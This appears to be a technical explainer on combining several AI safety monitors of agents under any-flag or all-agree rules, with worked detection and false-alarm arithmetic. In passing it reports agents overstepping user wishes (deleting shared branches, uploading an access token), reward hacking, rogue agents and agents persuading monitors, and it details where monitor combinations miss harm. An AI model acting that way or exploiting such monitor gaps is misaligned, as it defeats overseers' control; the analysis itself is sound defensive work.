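# Any-flag versus all-agree rules for combining AI safety monitors

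## What the monitors do and what the two rules mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending payments. Some of these actions do harm. The agent may have misread an instruction, an attacker may have planted an instruction in a web page the agent opened, or the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own. Developers therefore run monitors alongside their agents. A monitor is an automated system, usually a model or a classifier, that checks an agent's outputs or actions and can flag a problem. Each flag comes from one monitor, and an alert is the combined system's decision to act on the flags.

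A developer with several monitors needs a rule for when their flags raise an alert. The any-flag rule raises an alert if at least one monitor flags an action, while the all-agree rule raises one only if every monitor does. The any-flag rule misses less harm but raises more false alarms.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used as monitors. Such a monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main form of oversight for agents that AI developers run inside their own companies. The harms are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitors around the company's coding agent, lists some from an internal incident log. One agent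 deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help and went further than the user wanted.

The mildest consequence of an alert is a log entry that someone may read later. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions two stronger ones, automated safeguards and human review. Claude Code combines several responses. One monitor scans the files and web pages that the agent fetches. If it finds something that looks like a planted instruction, the system adds a warning to the text before the agent receives it. Another monitor checks risky commands before they run and blocks the ones it flags. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another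 route, so a mistaken block adds one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a human. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the same two limits for ordinary subscribers, who then go back to approving actions by hand.

Other designs send some actions straight to a person. In Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper*, a model called Decision-1 checks each proposed action for scope, potential damage and planted instructions. It returns probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code use them to allow the action, block it or pass it to a human. AI control is the study of how to oversee a possibly misaligned model with weaker ones. In that field, a monitor more often produces a suspicion score that determines which actions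 a human audits, according to Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026).

### Three kinds of monitor

The easiest monitor to build is a prompted language model. A developer writes a prompt that describes what counts as harmful, adds the text to be checked, sends both to a general-purpose model and reads the verdict from the reply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used three versions of Gemini 2.5 this way at Google DeepMind to catch users asking for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight alternative prompts and saw no significant improvement over their original. However, a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model.

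A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further for one job, labeling a piece of text "safe" or "unsafe" under a given policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the Qwen Team's Qwen3Guard. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls these guard models and notes that they often stay tied to their own list of harm categories. The guards in its experiments had no category for an agent that follows a planted instruction, which is one of the more common ways an agent goes wrong.

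A probe works on the agent's internals. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on those numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of the n tokens at one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned list of weights w, averages the results and adds a constant b:

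z = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

A standard function then converts z into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues did about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, partly because a few harmful lines in a long document barely change the average. A design that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens did better on long prompts. Probes can also check for misbehaviour by the agent itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect, in real time, an agent gaming how its task is graded.

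Large systems mix these kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring, from bottom to top, as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. A monitor can also be a plain program rather than a model, such as the rule engine in Zanolini's experiments on payment approval, which compares the fields of a payment with the records.

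Two monitors built on the same model can receive different inputs. The monitor that blocks commands in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve its commands, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they can contain planted instructions. When the company put this material back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's commands had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

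### How to measure a monitor

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful, is 2%. A monitor checks all 1,000 actions. It flags 15 of the 20 harmful ones, so its detection rate, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 75%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is 5%. (Many papers report the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate, or 25% here.)

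Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful actions. If this monitor works alone, every flag becomes an alert. That makes 64 alerts, 15 of them correct, for a precision of about 23%. It is easy to read a false alarm rate of 5% as "5% of the alerts are false", and that is badly wrong. In this example 77% of the alerts are false, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1 and even a small share of them is a lot of actions. In general:

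precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Detection rate and false alarm rate describe how a monitor handles harmful and harmless actions, respectively. Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are. If harmful actions are ten times rarer, the same monitor's precision can fall sharply.

Many monitors, including probes, produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the monitor flags. If the figures above came from a threshold of 0.5, raising it to 0.8 might leave the monitor flagging 10 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones. Detection would then drop from 75% to 50%, the false alarm rate would drop from 5% to about 1%, and precision would rise to 50%. A monitor with a score has a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each threshold, so a statement like "this monitor detects 75%" means little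 without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but its developer can shift the balance between detection and false alarms by rewording the prompt.

Anthropic measured these rates for the command monitor in Claude Code. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, or about 40 blocked actions. On 52 real overeager actions, the monitor missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

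The detection figure is much less certain than the other. Harmless actions are plentiful, but a real harmful action can enter a test set only after it has happened and somebody has noticed and labeled it. With 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 91%. The detection rate also varies with the type of harm. The same monitor detected about 94% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

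### The two rules

With two monitors there are four possible pairs of verdicts.

| Monitor A | Monitor B | Any-flag rule | All-agree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | alert | alert |
| flags | does not flag | alert | no alert |
| does not flag | flags | alert | no alert |
| does not flag | does not flag | no alert | no alert |

The any-flag rule is a logical OR and the all-agree rule is a logical AND. They give different results only in the two middle rows, where the monitors disagree, so choosing between them means deciding how to treat split verdicts. With more than two monitors, there are also rules in between. A k-of-n rule raises an alert if at least k of the n monitors flag, so k = 1 is the any-flag rule and k = n is the all-agree rule.

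The word "agree" is confusing here because monitors can agree to raise an alert or agree to let an action through. In an example that Zanolini uses, an agent tries to pay a supplier's invoice. Suppose three monitors check the payment and company policy requires all three to approve it. This is the any-flag rule, even though the monitors must all agree to approve, because a single objection stops the payment. The all-agree rule would stop the payment only if all three objected, so one approval would be enough to let it through.

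Writers state a rule in terms of approvals if they describe monitors as approvers, and in terms of flags if they describe them as detectors. If an action needs at least *a* approvals from *n* monitors, then *n* − *a* + 1 flags are enough to stop it.

- Three approvals needed out of three: one flag stops the action (any-flag).
- Two needed out of three: two flags stop it.
- One needed out of three: it takes all three flags (all-agree).

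A majority of three is the same rule in both vocabularies, which may be why the difference is easy to overlook.

Zanolini describes rules in terms of approvals, calling a rule "safe" if it lets no harmful action run and "live" if it holds up no harmless one. A missed detection is then a failure of safety, and a false alarm that blocks an action is a failure of liveness. "Defence in depth", in which an action must pass every layer, is the any-flag rule. Zanolini finds it the safest possible rule and the least live.

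A system described as having "layers of defence" can still use the all-agree rule between some of its checks. Anthropic uses the phrase for Claude Code, whose command monitor runs a quick check and then a slower one that re-examines whatever the quick one flagged. The system blocks a command only if both checks flag it.

The two wordings also produce different results when a monitor crashes or takes too long. Under "every monitor must approve", a missing verdict counts as a refusal and the action waits. Under "raise an alert if any monitor flags", a missing verdict counts as no flag and the action goes ahead. The two rules are equivalent in practice only if every monitor always answers. Zanolini's definitions group a monitor that never replies to a good action with one that wrongly rejects it. A developer who uses the flag wording has to decide separately how to treat a missing verdict.

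### The running example

As an example for comparing the rules, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful (a base rate of 0.01%). The company has two monitors, each with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitors' rates are near the 83% and 0.4% that Anthropic measured, and the base rate is an assumption.

Either monitor, working alone, does the following in a day:

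| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 | 989,921 |

It catches 80 harmful actions, misses 20 and raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. Someone who opened the alerts in random order would open about 126 for each harmful action found.

Precision is this low mostly because harmful actions are rare. If 1% of the actions were harmful, the same monitor would catch 8,000 of 10,000 harmful actions and raise 9,900 false alarms, for a precision of about 45%. At the base rate in the example, for half its alerts to be correct, a monitor that still caught 80 harmful actions a day could raise only 80 false alarms. That is a false alarm rate of 0.008%, which is 1/125 of the monitor's current rate.

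The second monitor has the same table. The table does not show whether the two monitors catch the same 80 harmful actions or different ones, or how many of their 9,999 false alarms fall on the same harmless actions.

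## How each rule changes detections and false alarms

What the two rules do with the company's monitors depends on how often both monitors flag the same action. The simplest assumption is that their errors are unrelated. Among harmful actions, a flag from monitor A then makes a flag from monitor B neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among harmless actions. (Over all actions together, the flags still coincide more often than chance would produce, because both monitors flag harmful actions more.)

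Statisticians call this conditional independence. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, assume it when combining medical tests, partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers usually report only how each test performs alone. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, explains that it holds for a network of sensors when they look for a known signal and separate noise disturbs each one. It fails if the same noise reaches several sensors or if the signal is unknown. An unknown signal is a concern for monitors because harmful actions take many forms, and a subtle one is probably harder for every monitor to detect. Real monitors do share errors, which changes the figures, but it makes sense to start with the case where errors are unrelated.

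### The formulas

The any-flag rule misses a harmful action only if every monitor misses it. With unrelated errors, the chance of that is the product of the monitors' separate chances of missing. The all-agree rule catches a harmful action only if every monitor catches it, so there the detection rates themselves multiply. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each of n monitors flags an action, the chance of an alert is:

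any-flag: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

all-agree: p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

The same two formulas give the whole system's detection rate when you put in the monitors' detection rates, and its false alarm rate when you put in their false alarm rates. So any-flag raises both rates, and all-agree lowers them.

In the running example, each monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The day's 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless actions divide as follows:

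| Verdicts | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 | 999,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100 |
| Only A flags | 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 | 999,900 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 9,899 |
| Only B flags | 16 | 9,899 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 980,002 |

The all-agree rule raises alerts only for the first row. It catches 64 harmful actions and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 64 out of 164, or 39%. The any-flag rule raises alerts for the first three rows. It catches 96 harmful actions and raises 19,898 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.5%. One monitor alone catches 80 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms, with a precision of 0.8%.

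Adding monitor B to monitor A under the any-flag rule produces 16 more detections and 9,899 more false alarms. That is about 620 extra alerts for each extra harmful action detected, compared with 126 alerts per detection for monitor A alone. Adding B under the all-agree rule removes 9,899 false alarms and loses 16 detections. The numbers are the same because the rules differ only on split verdicts. A split verdict is a very weak sign of harm in this example, since only about one in 620 concerns a harmful action.

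Doctors call the any-flag rule "believe the positive" and the all-agree rule "believe the negative". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that any-flag usually lowers precision and all-agree usually raises it, although there can be exceptions when the tests' results are strongly related.

More monitors of the same quality make both effects larger:

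| Number of monitors | Any-flag: harmful actions caught | Any-flag: false alarms | All-agree: harmful actions caught | All-agree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 9,999 | 80 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 96 | 19,898 | 64 | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | 29,698 | 51 | 1 |
| 5 | nearly 100 | 49,005 | 33 | almost none |

Under the any-flag rule, the third monitor adds about three detections and 9,800 false alarms. There is little harm left to catch, but the false alarms keep growing almost in proportion to the number of monitors. Under the all-agree rule, there are hardly any false alarms left for the third monitor to remove, but adding it still reduces detections.

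### Comparing the rules at the same alarm budget

The any-flag rule makes 96 detections against 64 for the all-agree rule, but it also raises about 200 times as many false alarms, so these figures don't show that it is better at finding harm. A company that could tolerate 19,898 false alarms a day would not keep an all-agree pair at 100. It would lower the two thresholds, so that each monitor flags more, until the pair raised as many false alarms as the company could tolerate, and the pair would catch more harm as a result. Likewise, a company that could tolerate only 100 false alarms a day would have to raise the thresholds of an any-flag pair and would lose some of its 96 detections.

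A fair comparison therefore fixes an alarm budget, the highest false alarm rate the company will accept from the whole system. It then gives each rule the thresholds that detect the most within that budget and compares the detection rates. Engineers have studied how to combine verdicts since the 1970s, for radar, sonar and other sensors that send short reports to a central station. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the results. It defines the task as choosing the sensors' thresholds and the combining rule together, to miss as little as possible within a given overall false alarm rate.

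The thresholds matter more than one might expect. Suppose the company's monitors answer only yes or no, so that nothing can move, and the budget is 1%. The any-flag rule breaks the budget and the all-agree rule leaves almost all of it unused. The company could raise an alert whenever both monitors flag, and toss a coin when they disagree. That would catch 64 + 16 = 80 harmful actions and raise 100 + 9,899 = 9,999 false alarms, exactly the same as one monitor alone. The second monitor would have added nothing. (Fanshawe and colleagues mention a medical version of the coin toss, which has the further drawback that two patients with identical results may get different diagnoses.)

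With fixed thresholds, a second monitor can even do damage. John Daugman, who developed methods for recognising people by the iris, showed this in a short note on identity checks. A biometric test looks for a match, so in the arithmetic a match corresponds to a flag. Accepting an impostor is then a false alarm, and rejecting the right person is a miss. Daugman, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, takes a weak test that makes each kind of error once in 100 tries and a strong one that makes each kind once in 1,000. He tries both on 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users:

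- The weak test alone makes 2,000 errors.
- The strong test alone makes 200.
- Accepting a person who passes either test leads to 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject, or 1,100 errors.
- Accepting only a person who passes both leads to 1 false accept and 1,099 false rejects, again 1,100 errors.

Each rule makes 5.5 times as many errors as the strong test alone. Under the "either" rule, the weak test adds about 1,000 false accepts to the strong test's 100, and it can correct at most the strong test's 100 false rejects. Under the "both" rule, it adds about 1,000 false rejects and can correct at most 100 false accepts.

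The false alarm rates of agent monitors can also differ by more than a factor of ten. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors on agents that have gone rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, while a monitor called StaticGuard caught 86% with a false alarm rate of 78%. At the test set's 8.1% base rate, the judge's precision is about 60% and StaticGuard's is about 9%. If their errors were unrelated, an any-flag pair would catch 99.4% of rogue behaviour, four percentage points more than the judge alone, but it would raise false alarms on 79% of harmless actions, and precision would fall from about 60% to about 10%. An all-agree pair would catch 82%, which is 13 points less than the judge alone, with a false alarm rate of 4.4% and a precision of about 62%.

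Daugman's conclusion applies to tests set to the threshold where their two error rates are equal. He adds that a combination can help if the weak test moves to a stricter threshold. For the "either" rule, he says the weak test's false accept rate must be below twice the strong test's error rate. This limit is too high if the strong test's threshold stays the same. The weak test can at most eliminate the strong test's false rejects, and it must add fewer false accepts than that, so the limit should be about equal to the strong test's error rate.

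Tao and Veldhuis, in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, answer the objection more fully. They search through all pairs of thresholds that keep the combined false accept rate at a fixed level and choose the pair with the fewest false rejects. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the combination is never worse than the better test alone, whichever rule they use, because they can switch off a useless test by setting it never to match under the "either" rule or always to match under the "both" rule.

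In Daugman's example this makes a large difference. Suppose both tests produce normally distributed scores (a bell curve) with the same spread for impostors and genuine users. If we tighten the strong test slightly, to 90 false accepts in 100,000, and the weak test much more, to 10, together they still make 100 false accepts, as many as the strong test made alone. The strong test now rejects about 111 genuine users in 100,000, but the weak test accepts 82% of genuine users even at its strict setting, so only about 19 fail both. Adding the weak test now cuts the total from 200 errors to about 119, whereas before the tests were tightened it multiplied the errors by 5.5.

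The guarantee assumes that the developer knows how each monitor's detection rate changes with its threshold. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions to measure this with. When thresholds are tuned on so few cases, the combination can easily perform worse in use than the better monitor alone.

Any-flag and all-agree are the only rules a developer should consider for combining two monitors. Viswanathan and Varshney explain that if errors are unrelated and the thresholds are sensible, an additional flag never turns an alert into no alert under the best rule. For two yes-or-no monitors, that leaves any-flag, all-agree, A alone and B alone, apart from the pointless rules that always or never raise an alert. Counting those pointless rules, there are 168 rules of this kind for four monitors and 7,581 for five.

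### When the harm shows in both scores

In this example, two monitors score every action. For harmless actions, each monitor's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful actions, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is still 1. The monitors judge the same evidence, and their errors are unrelated. The alarm budget is 1%.

With **one monitor**, the threshold is 2.33 because 1% of harmless actions score above it. A harmful action is flagged if it scores more than 0.33 above the average for harmful actions, which happens 37% of the time.

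Under the any-flag rule, two monitors have a combined false alarm rate of 1% if each has a rate of 0.501%, since 1 − (1 − 0.00501)² ≈ 1%. This requires a threshold of 2.57 on each score. Each monitor then catches 28.3% of harmful actions and misses 71.7%, so together they catch 1 − 0.717² ≈ 49%.

Under the **all-agree** rule, each monitor can have a false alarm rate of 10%, because the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The thresholds fall to 1.28. Each monitor then catches 76.4% of harmful actions, so the rule catches 0.764² = 58%.

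**Adding the scores.** The system adds the two scores and compares the total with one threshold, instead of combining two verdicts. For harmless actions, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41, so the threshold is 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.29. For harmful actions, the total averages 4, which is half a standard deviation above the threshold, so 69% of them exceed it.

A second monitor helps under all three methods, and the all-agree rule beats the any-flag rule by nine points. But in the running example, where the thresholds were fixed, the any-flag rule caught more.

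Each action can be plotted as a point, with monitor A's score on the horizontal axis and monitor B's on the vertical axis. Harmless actions cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 2). The all-agree rule raises an alert when both scores exceed 1.28, which includes the centre of the harmful cluster. The any-flag rule raises an alert when either score exceeds 2.57. This excludes the centre of the harmful cluster, because a typical harmful action gets fairly high scores from both monitors but an extremely high score from neither. A rule based on the sum of the scores separates the clusters with a diagonal line, and no other rule can do better for scores with exactly this distribution.

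The difference between 58% and 69% is the loss from reducing each score to a yes or a no. Under the all-agree rule, a score of 1.2 from one monitor blocks an alert even if the other monitor's score is 5. Viswanathan and Varshney describe this loss in sensor networks, where the central station receives only part of what each sensor measured.

Under the all-agree rule, only the pair's combined false alarms have to stay within the budget, so each monitor can have a threshold that would be far too low to use alone. Each monitor in the pair raises a false alarm on one harmless action in ten, which in the running example would mean 100,000 false alarms a day from a single monitor. Tsitsiklis makes the same point about sensors, arguing that the messages that are best for the whole system can be very poor when read as separate decisions. A team that tunes each monitor to work well alone and then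 requires both to agree will set the thresholds far too high and miss harm that the pair could have caught.

The two monitors in this example work best with equal thresholds. False alarm rates of 5% and 20% also multiply to 1%, but detection falls from 58% to 56%. Tsitsiklis notes that identical sensors sometimes do better with different thresholds, although numerical experiments suggest that equal thresholds usually perform as well or nearly as well.

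#### The running example at equal budgets

The company's monitors are better than the ones in the worked case. If their scores are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 80% at a false alarm rate of 1% means that harmful actions score 3.17 higher on average. The same steps then give the number of harmful actions caught, out of 100, at three budgets:

| Method | 100 false alarms a day | 9,999 false alarms a day | 19,898 false alarms a day |
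|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 29 | 80 | 87 |
| Any-flag | 41 | 92 | 96 |
| All-agree | 64 | 94 | 96 |
| Adding the scores | 78 | 98 | 99 |

The original comparison used a different budget for each rule. The any-flag rule caught 96 at the generous budget, and the all-agree rule caught 64 at the tight one. At the generous budget the all-agree rule also catches 96, so nearly all of the original difference came from the budget. At the tight budget the all-agree rule catches far more than the any-flag rule.

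The all-agree rule's lead shrinks as the false alarm budget grows, and then the any-flag rule moves ahead. This happens at a false alarm rate of about 3% with these monitors and about 11% with the weaker monitors of the worked case. *Optimal data fusion strategies using multiple-sensor detection systems* (Aziz, Tummala and Cristi, 1997) credits Stearns with showing in 1983, for two sensors, that the all-agree rule is superior at low false alarm rates and the any-flag rule at high ones. Monitors of AI agents usually work at low false alarm rates, because harmless actions are so common.

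With more than two monitors, both rules can miss harmful actions that an intermediate rule would catch. Suppose five monitors score like the two in the worked case, again with a false-alarm budget of 1%. The any-flag rule catches 65% of harmful actions and the all-agree rule 81%, but a rule that requires three flags out of five catches 92%. Viswanathan and Varshney report more generally that neither the any-flag rule nor the all-agree rule is optimal for a large number of sensors.

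Combining real monitors helps less than these calculations suggest. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 language-model monitors on code with hidden backdoors and found that the gain from combining them shrank as the monitors improved.

### When the harm shows in only one score

Now suppose the two monitors look for different things. One might check an agent's commands for leaked passwords, while the other checks whether the agent has gone beyond the user's instructions. A leaked password raises the first score by 2 on average but leaves the second as it would be for a harmless action. The scores for harmless actions are the same as in the worked case, so all the thresholds from that case still meet the 1% budget.

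Under the any-flag rule, the monitor that can detect the harm still misses 71.7% of it, and the other monitor flags it only by accident, in 0.5% of cases. Together they catch 1 − 0.717 × 0.995 ≈ 29% of the harm.

Under the all-agree rule, both monitors must flag an action to raise an alert. The first monitor flags 76.4% of the harmful actions, but the second flags them only by chance, 10% of the time, so the pair catches about 8% (0.764 × 0.1).

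**Adding the scores.** The second score adds only noise, so the total now averages 2 for a harmful action. The threshold is still 3.29, which is 0.91 standard deviations above that average, and the total exceeds it 18% of the time.

The results of the two cases together are:

| Method | Threshold | Harm shows in both scores | Harm shows in one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.33 | 37% | 37% or 1% |
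| Any-flag | 2.57 on each | 49% | 29% |
| All-agree | 1.28 on each | 58% | 8% |
| Adding the scores | 3.29 on the total | 69% | 18% |

The ranking of the two rules has reversed. These harmful actions tend to score near 2 on one monitor and near 0 on the other. The all-agree rule misses nearly all of them because it requires both scores to be above 1.28.

The any-flag rule catches 29%, less than the 37% that the right monitor would catch alone with the whole budget. But a developer who runs only one monitor has to guess which kind of harm will occur. If half of the harmful actions show only in A's score and half only in B's, one monitor catches 37% of one half and 1% of the other, or 19% overall, while the any-flag pair still catches 29%.

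Giving one monitor the whole budget can catch more harmful actions than splitting it equally. If nine in ten harmful actions showed only in A's score, giving A the whole budget would catch 34%, compared with 29% for an equal split. Tao and Veldhuis's method would nearly or completely switch off monitor B in this situation. A developer might still keep B running if the remaining tenth contained the worst harms.

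With more specialised monitors, a simple way to stay within the false-alarm budget is to divide it equally among them. *Distributed Detection in Sensor Networks with Limited Range Multi-Modal Sensors* (2008) describes this as the Bonferroni procedure and calls the resulting limit on each sensor highly restrictive. With ten monitors and a budget of 1%, each may raise false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless actions. In the example, each monitor's threshold would rise to 3.09, so the monitor would catch only 14% of the harm it specialises in. Each specialist added to an any-flag system therefore makes the others less sensitive, and one that covers a rare or trivial harm may not be worth adding.

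The division is safe even if the monitors' errors are related. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that the false alarm rate of an any-flag pair cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates.

In general, the any-flag rule suits monitors that look for different things, because a monitor that doesn't flag an action may not check for the harm involved. The all-agree rule can suit monitors that judge the same thing, because when one of them doesn't flag an action, that is real evidence that the action is harmless.

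Most systems fall between the two cases. Suppose some harmful actions raise both scores and the rest raise only one. With the figures above, the all-agree rule beats the any-flag rule if fewer than about 32% of harmful actions raise only one score. Adding the scores beats the any-flag rule until that share reaches about 66%. The second monitor may also respond to the same harm, but more weakly. If a harmful action raises the first score by 2, the all-agree rule beats the any-flag rule once the action raises the second score by about 1.1.

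Two monitors with similar descriptions may cover different harms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on two collections of harmful material. The model flagged 85% of a hand-picked set of violations, with a false alarm rate of 9%. On planted instructions from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, it flagged only 54%, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its categories of harmful content covered only part of what can go wrong with an agent. An all-agree rule combining this model with a monitor built for planted instructions would discard almost half of that monitor's correct flags, assuming the two monitors' errors are unrelated.

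### How far the result depends on the scores

The worked cases assume normal distributions, and other distributions can reverse which rule is better. Aziz and colleagues report in their abstract that the best rule for combining sensors depends on the probability distribution as well as the false alarm rate and signal strength.

For example, some monitors, such as those that match known attack patterns, either recognise an attack with certainty or miss it entirely. Suppose two such monitors look for the same attacks. Each gives 40% of the attacks an unmistakably high score and scores the other 60% like harmless actions. Whether one monitor recognises an attack is independent of whether the other does. The budget is again 1%.

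- One monitor catches the 40% that it recognises and 1% of the rest, or about 41%.
- Under the any-flag rule, each monitor catches 40% plus 0.5% of the rest, or 40.3%. Together they catch 1 − 0.597² = 64%.
- Under the all-agree rule with equal thresholds, each catches 40% plus 10% of the rest, or 46%. Both catch 0.46² = 21%.

Although both monitors judge the same thing, the any-flag rule catches three times as many attacks as the all-agree rule. Loosening the thresholds does not help here, because a monitor cannot tell an attack it fails to recognise from a harmless action. Using only one of the monitors would work better than requiring both to agree.

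The opposite shape favours the all-agree rule even more than the normal case does. Suppose each monitor gives every harmful action a high score but also gives a random 5% of harmless actions scores that are just as high. No threshold can separate these two groups, so a single monitor that catches every harmful action must have a false alarm rate of at least 5%. If the two monitors' false alarms are independent, requiring both to flag cuts the rate to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and still catches every harmful action.

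At low false alarm rates, the all-agree rule has the advantage when a typical harmful action raises both monitors' scores moderately, and the any-flag rule has the advantage when it raises one score a lot and leaves the other unchanged. The second pattern can occur because the monitors have different jobs or because each is unreliable at the same job. A developer can check which pattern applies by plotting the two scores of known harmful actions against each other, although there may be few real ones to plot.

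Tao and Veldhuis found similar differences in real biometric data. They expected the "either" rule to do well because some genuine users score unusually poorly on one test, for instance because of recording conditions. They combined tests of the face's surface texture and three-dimensional shape, set the thresholds on 100 people and tried them on 56 others. The "either" rule did better than adding the scores with one pair of matching algorithms and about equally well with another. On a different dataset, of face video and speech, adding the scores did better in one example, and in another the better method depended on the false accept rate.

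Tao and Veldhuis avoid the choice by treating the sum of the scores as a third test and joining all three with the "either" rule. The company's monitors would then raise an alert if A's score is very high, B's score is very high, or the total is high. The first two conditions catch harm that shows in only one score, and the third catches harm that shows moderately in both. Each condition uses part of the alarm budget, so all three thresholds have to be somewhat stricter than they would be alone. In their biometric examples, the combined method did better than the "either" rule or the sum alone, though sometimes only slightly.

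## Correlated errors between monitors

The formulas in the previous section multiply the monitors' separate error rates, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Real monitors often fail on the same cases. If monitor A lets a harmful command through because it looks like routine maintenance, monitor B may well do the same. Engineers of industrial safety systems call this common-cause failure.

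The phi coefficient, φ, measures how strongly two monitors' errors are correlated. For each case, write 1 for a monitor that errs and 0 for one that does not. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for monitors that err on exactly the same cases. If both monitors have the same error rate p, then:

P(both err) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If monitors A and B each err with probability p and their errors have correlation φ, both err on the same case with probability p² + φp(1 − p). When φ = 0, this reduces to the p² from the previous section. Dividing the joint probability by p gives the chance that B errs on a case where A has erred, which is p + φ(1 − p).

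### The running example with correlated errors

Suppose the correlation φ between the errors of the company's two monitors is 0.4 for both harmful and harmless actions. Each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions (p = 0.2), so both miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4% of them. Each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions (p = 0.01), so both flag 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.0099 = 0.406% of them.

| Verdicts | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
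|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 70.4 | 4,060 |
| Only A flags | 9.6 | 5,939 |
| Only B flags | 9.6 | 5,939 |
| Neither flags | 10.4 | 983,962 |

With correlated errors, the any-flag rule catches about 90 harmful actions and raises 15,900 false alarms, compared with 96 and 19,898 when the errors were unrelated. The all-agree rule catches about 70 and raises 4,060 false alarms, about 40 times the 100 it raised with unrelated errors, and its precision falls from 39% to 1.7%.

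Correlated errors weaken the all-agree rule so much because it removes a false alarm from A only if B doesn't repeat it. B repeats 1 in 100 of A's false alarms when the monitors' errors are unrelated, but about 41 in 100 when φ = 0.4. When errors are this rare, even a φ of 0.01, too small to notice in a test, nearly doubles the pair's false alarms, from 100 to 199.

| φ | Any-flag: harmful actions caught | Any-flag: false alarms | All-agree: harmful actions caught | All-agree: false alarms |
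|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 19,898 | 64 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 18,908 | 66 | 1,090 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 15,938 | 70 | 4,060 |
| 0.8 | 83 | 11,979 | 77 | 8,019 |
| 1 | 80 | 9,999 | 80 | 9,999 |

As φ rises, split verdicts become rarer and the two rules converge. At φ = 1 the monitors never disagree, so both rules give the same result as one monitor.

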